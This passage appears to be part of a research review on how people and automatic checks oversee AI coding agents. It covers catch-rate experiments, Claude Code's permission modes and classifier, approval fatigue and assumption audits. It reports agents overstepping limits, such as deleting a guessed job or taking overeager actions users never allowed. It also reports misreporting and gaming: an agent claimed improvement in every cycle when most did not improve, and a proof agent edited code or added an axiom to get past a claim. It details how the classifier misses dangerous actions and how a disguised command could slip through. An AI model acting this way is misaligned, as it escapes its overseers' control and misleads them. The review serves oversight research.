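For 29 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, participants ran no check aimed at a particular requirement. In 6 of those cases they relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in 23 they did something generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions. In another 5 cases, they tested a sensible risk, but the wrong one.

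Participants did not always fix a defect after producing evidence of it. Someone who sees a balance of 40 after a full refund still has to notice that it should be zero, correct the rule and verify the new version. In 5 cases participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant, and in another 4 they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they were better at recognising the defect when they had evidence that revealed it. They recognised it in 11 of 15 such cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Seeing the earlier results may have helped. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and the study can't separate the two effects because everyone saw their results. The 51.4%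 figure is probably closer to what suspicious reviewers achieve than to what people achieve in ordinary work.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught and fixed the defect. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed or failed to fix the defect. Even in the second round, after they had seen their earlier mistakes, their confidence averaged 3.94 when they failed and 4.22 when they succeeded.

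Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 3.49 for failures and 4.14 for successes. These ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than others. So "Did you look at this more carefully than usual?" is probably a better question at a checkpoint than "Are you sure?"

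Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. The longer time includes the repair, which they could only start after finding the defect. Five more minutes would therefore not necessarily have led them to fix the defect in the other tasks.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, the extra care would wear off well before the next checkpoint in a long session.

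The experiment was artificial in ways that could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The functions were short and two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, which should have made defects easier to find. Participants could also compare the code with a written list of requirements, which the user in the invented export example did not have. But little was at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. The 39% catch rate is for hidden defects in code, and the rate for wrong premises in an agent's notes could be quite different.

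### Does a better display help?

If people fail mainly because they test the wrong things, an interface could point them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that can browse the web, run code and work with files. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve or refuse irreversible actions. A log describes each step with summaries and screenshots.

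In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. A pizza order went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and a calculation of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12. Most of the aquarium errors came from wrong assumptions. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

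Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several judged the final answer without reading the log. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but still trusted the answer.

The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants then judged whether the answer was correct.

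| Display | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Participants did best with the specification but took longest with it. Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart gave them little else to judge by.

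For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full Magentic-UI log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the passage and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
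| Time when participants spotted a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in each condition, so they caught 54% of the errors with both the ordinary log and the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary log. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, and the rise in confidence on missed errors is only just distinguishable from chance.

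The new interface made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, plausibly because its ticks and notes repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote them by hand and deliberately followed that account, so a requirement that the log wrongly listed as met got a green tick. One participant reasoned that the result was probably correct because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but all three came from the agent's account of its work.

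### What an audit has to put in front of a person

To audit an agent's premises, a person needs to see each one, where it came from, and some evidence that would look different if it were false. The table applies this to the refund code, the aquarium passes and the export example.

| Premise | Source | Check that comes out the same either way | Check that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
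| A refund leaves the total unchanged | The agent's reading of the requirements | Rerun an example without refunds | Enter a charge and an equal refund; the total should be 0 |
| The family lives outside Washington | An assumption by the agent | Redo the arithmetic | Ask the user where they live |
| The youth ticket has a certain price | The agent's estimate after a failed search | Redo the arithmetic | Find the price on the aquarium's own site |
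| The export must stay under 10 MB | A guess based on an old mail script | Confirm that the file is 9.1 MB | Ask the user how the file will reach the billing system |

The third column contains the checks people tend to choose. Participants in the interface study often verified the calculations, where right and wrong are clear, and missed an error elsewhere. Such an error can exist even when the arithmetic is correct in every row.

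The source of a premise marks it as a guess, as a label on the 10 MB note would have done, and also shows who can confirm it. A second program could look up the ticket price, but only the user knows where the family lives, so a human checkpoint is better used to ask about the family's location.

Stating the expected result next to the test, as the table does for refunds, would probably help. In the Python experiment, five inspections failed after the revealing evidence had appeared. "The total should be 0" is hard to misread when the screen shows 40. Nobody has tested this addition, and an agent that writes the expected result may write down its own misunderstanding, so the user or an independent program would have to supply it from the original requirements.

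Even a complete audit covers only the assumptions the agent lists. Two participants in the interface study became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an agent will leave out any guess it fails to identify as a guess.

### Asking people to state their grounds

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose asking users short questions, which they call reasoning probes, before they approve something at high-stakes moments. Their two examples are "what assumption does this approval rest on?" and "what evidence would change your mind?"

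The proposal is one of many in a position paper that has no experiment of its own. The paper argues more broadly that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision needs. The more an agent does by itself, the less practice its supervisor gets and the less they know about the state of the work. Developers may make this worse by training agents on users' approvals, because tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Probes would interrupt the habit of approving work after a skim by making the user think before clicking.

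A probe could have helped in the Python experiment. One participant said they had run the tests and the compulsory checks and, when both passed, assumed that the solution was correct. An honest answer to the probe's first question would have been "that the checks cover all the requirements", but the instructions had explicitly stated that they did not.

Probes could have raised the share of defects fixed from 39% to roughly 66%, or about 47 of the 71. This estimate assumes that probes would have turned all 29 unfocused inspections into focused ones, and that these would have succeeded as often as the 40 focused inspections participants actually made (65%). It is optimistic, since the people who already ran focused tests were probably better programmers. Probes would also do little for someone who tested the right thing but misread the result.

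Another suggestion from Mitchell and colleagues looks more promising for that problem: users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Someone who wrote down "zero" before running the refund test can compare that number with the 40.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of such questions, an experiment with 214 people. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can continue. Participants worked on writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

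The question about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which suggests that user preference is a poor basis for choosing between such prompts.

This supports asking about premises, but it doesn't settle the case for probes. Participants looked for assumptions in the AI's plan, whereas users answering a probe have to say what their own approval is based on. Participants also reviewed writing in a short study, while one person could get the same question many times in a long agent session.

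*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* gives a reason for doubt. Its participants also had to write down why they accepted or rejected each answer, but only after deciding, and those who accepted wrong answers easily found reasons. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A user could answer the first probe the same way and then approve. The second probe seems harder to satisfy with a general impression because it asks for a specific observation. In the refund task, a good answer would be "a charge and an equal refund that don't cancel out", which is what the user needs to check for.

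The main objection is the extra effort. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the prompts that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. If a thoughtful answer takes 30 seconds, requiring one for all 200 permission prompts in the earlier invented session would add 100 minutes, and the answers would surely get worse along the way. Requiring one for only five important decisions would add two and a half minutes.

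Suppose there is a 30% chance of an error, and catching it saves five minutes. By the break-even rule from the previous section, a 30-second question then needs to raise the catch rate by about 33 percentage points, which is more than the 27 points in the optimistic estimate above. If catching the error saves an hour, 3 points are enough. Probes therefore make sense before an agent builds hours of work on a premise, but hardly ever before it runs a routine command.

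Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many of them reviewers catch. This would measure the catch rate directly, as the Python experiment did. A team could compare reviews with and without the questions to find out whether the questions work for its own reviewers. The planted errors would have to include false premises as well as visible faults, and someone would have to remove every one that the reviewers missed.

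## Permission prompts, plan approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

For most of its history, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked the user by default to approve every file change and shell command. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace these prompts with an automatic check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the main evidence for the change, an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89%.

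That is the largest published measurement of how well people catch errors at an agent's prompts. But it concerns dangerous commands, and a wrong premise usually leads to commands that look harmless.

### The modes and their stops

Claude Code users choose a permission mode, which determines when the agent stops for approval. The table is based on Anthropic's November 2026 documentation.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | When the agent stops for a person |
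|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project and read-only commands | Before most file edits, shell commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common commands such as copying and deleting, inside the project | Before most other commands |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | When the plan is ready |
| Auto | Reads and edits in the project, and whatever the automatic check allows | After repeated blocks, or where the user's own rules require a prompt |
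| Don't ask | What the user approved in advance and actions that never need approval | Never; the agent receives a refusal instead |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Before a few extreme actions, such as deleting the home directory |

In plan mode the agent studies the project and writes a proposal. The user can then approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A user who picks auto mode may have no other scheduled stop until the work is finished.

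Outside these modes, the agent can stop to ask a question, and the user can interrupt it while it works. Users can also write "ask" rules, which force a prompt before a particular command even in auto mode. The documentation suggests such a rule for pushing code to a shared repository and calls it a human checkpoint.

Auto mode launched in March 2026 as a preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away but couldn't because of the constant prompts. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By November, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan, unless the user had chosen another default.

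### How the automatic check decides

The check is a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Most actions skip it, because in auto mode the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which a quick pass allows or flags each action, erring towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged ones. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

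The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision, and removes the results of actions so that hostile instructions hidden in a file can't either. This also removes information about where claims came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

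The classifier can still stop some actions that rest on a guess. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. But it would almost certainly allow the export in the invented example, because the guess about a 10 MB limit leads only to a smaller CSV file, which is neither destructive nor unauthorised.

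Anthropic has published miss rates for four sets of dangerous actions.

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the 1,053-tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | Not given | 7% |

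The first set, in which the agent was trying to help and went beyond what the user had allowed, is probably the closest to ordinary work. It has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. After each of these false alarms, the agent had to retry, but no person was interrupted.

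In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, has not authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the agent, reading a requirement into the user's words that isn't there.

A restriction the user states during a session can also lapse. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes only while that message is in the session record, and the message can disappear when the harness condenses the record. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must last the whole session.

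### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the purpose. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor logged the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

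The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic then ran the automatic check on the same commands, and it blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had missed. The company also reports that the check missed 6 commands that the testers caught. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
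|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who reviewed every command after the automatic check would have added almost nothing here. The two together caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. At their usual refusal rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

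Every command went through both kinds of review, so no tester chose between them. The gap therefore can't come from careful and careless people choosing different modes, as it could in data from ordinary use.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and presumably had a say in what counted as dangerous. Its post doesn't list the commands, and the check was built to block commands of this kind. A different selection of commands could have narrowed the gap, but only a very different one could have closed it.

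The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not in their own codebases and a command that would be a disaster on a company's servers does no lasting damage in a test environment. Some may have approved it for that reason. However, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more attentive than usual. The 13.6% is probably too low for an engineer who knowingly works on a live database, but it may be about right for someone clicking through prompts on a side project.

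Each session had only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic reports how often testers caught it but not how often they refused the harmless ones, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

The most important distinction for this report is between a dangerous command and a wrong premise. Almost any experienced programmer would agree that a command to erase the home directory is dangerous, whatever the task. Whether a 10 MB limit is wrong depends on how the user intends to deliver the file, which neither a hired tester nor a classifier could know. People may be better than the automatic check at catching mistakes about what they want, but they may also do worse than 13.6%, because such mistakes rarely appear in the text of a permission prompt.

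### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automatic check blocked the same share throughout. Anthropic calls the testers' decline "approval fatigue" and says that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In the invented session from the first section, 6 of 200 prompts should be refused. If those six are spread evenly, and the user catches 17% of those among the first 50 prompts and 5% of the rest, the user would catch about 0.5 of the six dangerous commands on average. The check, at its rate of 89%, would catch slightly more than five.

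Late in their sessions, the testers refused clearly dangerous commands 5% of the time. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all permission prompts. The two groups are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the testers were barely reading the prompts by then.

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompts at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster and approved more readily from the start. Paying less attention is also somewhat reasonable, because a person who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good evidence that the next one will be harmless, and reading it closely takes as much effort as before.

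Prompts worked much better in an independent experiment where people had more reason to read them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

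Several differences could explain the gap between this figure and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while a programmer's prompt shows a command. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, compared with a single prompt in a whole session, and the study took about 11 minutes. Participants still approved two in five of the actions nobody had asked for. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which looks helpful and does no obvious harm.

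Yan also tested whether people read more carefully when they get fewer prompts. In a second group, a language model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, so cutting the prompts by almost half brought no visible improvement. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

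A third group wrote standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, more than either other group. Some of these participants joined later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Ask rules in Claude Code similarly guarantee that a prompt appears, but not that anyone reads it.

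In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described giving up on reading the information in prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving, rather than growing trust. A product that treats every approval as a sign of what the user wants would therefore sometimes be wrong.

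Being a careful person does not seem to do much to prevent careless approvals either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the 61% is a rough estimate. It suggests that developers may save their attention for the code and treat the prompts as an obstacle.

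### What a prompt leaves out

Paying attention isn't always enough, because some prompts don't contain the information a person needs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of the 290 reports, 97 are about Claude Code. Across all products, 158 reports describe harm that had happened, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws that nobody had yet exploited.

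User review played a part in 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had switched prompts off or approved everything automatically. In 31, the user faced a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show the script. Long commands cause the opposite problem, because the prompt shows too much detail. In one case, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line that tested whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One option approved the command and also turned off future prompts for the tool that edits files in place, so choosing it for a one-word change would have let many later edits run without a prompt.

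The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people post about an agent that erased their home directory but don't file a report when a prompt works. The figures describe only how failures happened when they were bad enough to write about. An AI agent labelled most of the reports, although the researchers reviewed its labels and had labelled 100 reports by hand.

Automatic checks, like human reviewers, can lack information. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. The command looks normal, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He wants more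 independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

Zhong and colleagues propose having people check a command's effects rather than the command itself. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back all of an agent's changes, shows what each command did, and lets the user accept or discard the changes at the end. It asks for permission during the session only when a command touches something sensitive, such as a password file. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see those effects noticed and reversed them. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

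This gives the reviewer much better evidence about lost or altered files. It would help less in the export example, where the list of effects would show one new 9.1 MB CSV file, as the user expects. To notice the missing tax numbers, the user would need to know that the agent had dropped columns and why.

### What the records of ordinary use add

Anthropic also has data from ordinary use of Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in the company's earlier post. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it notes that most of the commands are probably safe.

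A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, as the invented session of 200 prompts showed, and real prompts may deserve refusal even less often than the ones in that session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, found that only 0.8% of the actions sampled from its developer interface appeared irreversible. The evidence for inattention comes instead from the experiment, where everyone who approved the swapped prompt approved something dangerous.

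The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any command, often by allowing every Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automatic check was no check, which makes the default easier to defend than it would be on the 13.6% alone.

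Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. They seem to read plans, or at least to have opinions about them. A plan comes at the start of the work, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants.

The 39% includes more than caught mistakes, because users must choose "No, keep planning" to change anything through the approval menu. They do this when the agent has misunderstood them, but also when they think of something new or prefer another approach. Users can reject several versions of one plan. If they reject 39% of all presented plans, they reject about 0.64 for each one they accept, so one extra round for most plans would be enough to produce the figure. Users who enter plan mode have often chosen to be consulted, whereas permission prompts came with the default settings.

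Users are evidently willing to push back on plans, which is a reason to put premises there. But the rejection rate isn't evidence that users will find the wrong premises. Measuring that would require a test that plants wrong assumptions in plans and counts how many people catch.

Two more of Anthropic's comparisons favour auto mode, and both are open to the objection that users chose their mode.

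From May to June 2026, Anthropic looked at sessions flagged by its safety systems, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model scored the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

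Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who switched it on may have been more experienced or used it for safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage. Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence than its direct connection to real harm would suggest.

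The second is that auto-mode users in companies submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Some of the increase could well come from agents no longer waiting for approval. But developers who keep agents running all day have more reason to turn on auto mode, and they would submit more pull requests in any mode. The count also doesn't measure how many silent defects the changes contain.

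| Comparison | Result | How the groups arose |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and automatic check, on dangerous commands | 13.6% and 89% caught | Both judged the same commands |
| Testers early and late in a session | About 17% and 5% caught | Anthropic doesn't report random placement |
| Permission prompts and plans, in ordinary use | 3% and 39% rejected | Different decisions, often by different users |
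| Manual and auto mode, in flagged sessions | 6.3% and 2.4% with serious unrequested harm | Users chose the mode |
| Companies' auto-mode users and other users | About 25% more pull requests | Users chose the mode |

### Interruptions, and the agent's own questions

A user who turns off the prompts can still watch and step in. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people do more of both as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

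Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the pattern may arise simply because an agent that stops before every command lets the user redirect it at the prompt, so there is less need to interrupt.

The experienced users were also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. They may have been comfortable with automatic approval from early on, in which case the curve partly reflects who stays with the product rather than how users change. Default settings also affect the curve, because at the time every new user began with manual approval and had to find the automatic option.

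Claude, the language model behind the product, sorted a large sample of stops by cause. The table gives the most common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
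| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change requirements partway | 5% |

People most often interrupt Claude Code to correct it or add context, which is the closest thing in these records to catching a wrong premise. This reason accounts for 32% of interruptions. If the share is the same among experienced users, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. We can't tell how many turns needed it. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most of these interruptions came early in short pieces of work. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for an early mistake to spread.

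The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The agent also doesn't ask about guesses it has mistaken for facts.

Even with that limit, of the stops in Claude Code, a question from the agent comes closest to testing a premise, and the new default makes such questions rarer. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although the agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly depend on it. The new default also replaced permission prompts with an automatic check. The 1,053-tester experiment supports that replacement but did not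 examine the effect of discouraging questions about the task.

The second change could do substantial harm on vague tasks. In the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, agents that were given a missing goal early succeeded about twice as often as agents that never got it. A user who wants the agent to ask clarifying questions in auto mode has to request them in the task instructions. Ask rules match the text of a command, so they can make the agent stop before every push to a shared repository, but not before it writes down a guess.

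## Written lists of assumptions and periodic audits of them

A person can question an agent's assumption only if they know the agent has made one. In a premise audit, the agent lists its assumptions, and a person or a program tests the ones that matter. No published experiment appears to have measured how many false assumptions people catch when they do this on a schedule. The nearest evidence concerns agents that check their own work, and Hedwig, a coding agent that learns how often to consult its user.

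### The audit, step by step

1. List the premises that the current work relies on.
2. Mark the source of each one: the user said it, the agent observed it, or the agent inferred it from something else.
3. State what would change if the premise were false.
4. Test the premises with serious consequences.
5. Revise everything that depended on a premise that failed, including notes and summaries.

In the invented customer export, an audit at step 15, before any file exists, might produce this list:

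| Premise | Source | What changes if it is false | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file must be a CSV | The user said so | The agent converts the file | None needed |
| "All customer records" includes every column | The agent's reading of the request | The agent may leave some columns out | Ask the user |
| This database holds the current customers | Inferred from its name | The whole export is out of date | Look up the newest customer |
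| The file will go out by e-mail | Inferred from an old mail script | The 10 MB limit loses its basis | Ask the user |
| The export must stay under 10 MB | Guessed, assuming e-mail | The agent has no reason to drop columns | Settle the e-mail question first |

The third column shows which entries are worth testing. If there is a 40% chance that the e-mail premise is wrong, and finding out at the end would waste an hour, the expected loss is 24 minutes. Asking the user takes half a minute. The database premise has perhaps a 5% chance of being wrong, but the expected loss is still three minutes and the agent can check it in seconds. The CSV premise came directly from the user and is easy to fix, so asking about it again would only annoy them.

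If the user replies that they will upload the file through a website, the e-mail assumption is wrong and the 10 MB limit no longer applies. An agent that learns this at step 15 only has to correct its notes, but at step 30 it would also have to correct the summary and restore the missing columns. Without the source column, the agent could lose track of where the limit came from and keep it even after dropping the e-mail assumption.

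*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) takes a similar approach to claims of finished work, using an automatic audit to check each one before it enters the record that later rounds rely on.

Nobody would read a list of everything an agent assumes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, recommends attaching assumptions to the claims they support, but aims to show only the critical ones. It also warns that later changes can invalidate earlier evidence and approvals. For example, if someone restores the database from an old backup at step 20, an earlier check on the newest customer no longer counts.

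Writing the list early also helps because agents in long runs tend to treat intermediate results as confirmation of their assumptions instead of a reason to recheck them, according to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. An agent that believes in the limit will see a finished 9.1 MB file as success. If it has already written "if this is false, there is no reason to drop columns", it has at least recorded what depends on that belief.

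The agent may still leave its worst guess off the list. In formal proof, unlike most work, a program can write the list instead. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped prove that xv6, a small operating system kernel, works correctly. An automatic report listed every axiom, or statement assumed without proof, that the main theorem relied on. When an agent couldn't prove one claim, it changed the kernel's source code on one attempt and added a new axiom on another. The report exposed the axiom, and the claim turned out to be unprovable because the kernel had a bug.

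An ordinary session has no equivalent of that report, because an agent can use a guess without declaring it. The xv6 developers also reviewed an agent's status document at checkpoints to uncover implicit assumptions. This was a human audit of assumptions in real work, but the developers did not measure how often it succeeded.

### An agent that attacks its own assumptions

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe a registry of assumptions for agents that run in repeated cycles over days or weeks. It lists the few assumptions on which the whole operation depends. At regular intervals, and also when results worsen several times in a row, the agent must challenge each assumption by stating what the alternative would be if it were wrong and giving reasons for keeping or discarding it.

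Park and Choi did not test the registry, which they call an unvalidated design note. They say the model's capability limits how well the registry can work, but the paper doesn't include the discussion of this limit that they announce. In the routine, the agent has to give reasons but doesn't have to run a test, so it can keep a false assumption if it can argue for it.

Their experiment examined a related problem, whether an agent can tell if its own work is improving. In each run, an agent edited a website over six cycles to increase sign-ups, and one of three judges decided whether to keep each change. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from the page's size, text length, number of steps and whether it had a clear sign-up button. Each judge had three runs, for 54 cycles in total.

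The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

| Who decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Average sign-ups at the end (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0%, by design | 0% | 113.0 |

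In one run where the agent judged its own work, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added user testimonials and similar features, and sign-ups fell to 91. These additions relied on the plausible assumption that testimonials persuade people to sign up. If asked to challenge that assumption, the agent could have given good reasons to keep it, because the evidence against it was in figures the agent couldn't see.

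A second task had five requirements that anyone could check against the files, such as an e-mail field and exactly three steps. On this task, the stronger model accepted no unhelpful changes, but the agent judging itself still accepted every change, half of which were unhelpful. This suggests using a separate model to audit assumptions that can be checked against the files, and checking the rest against other evidence.

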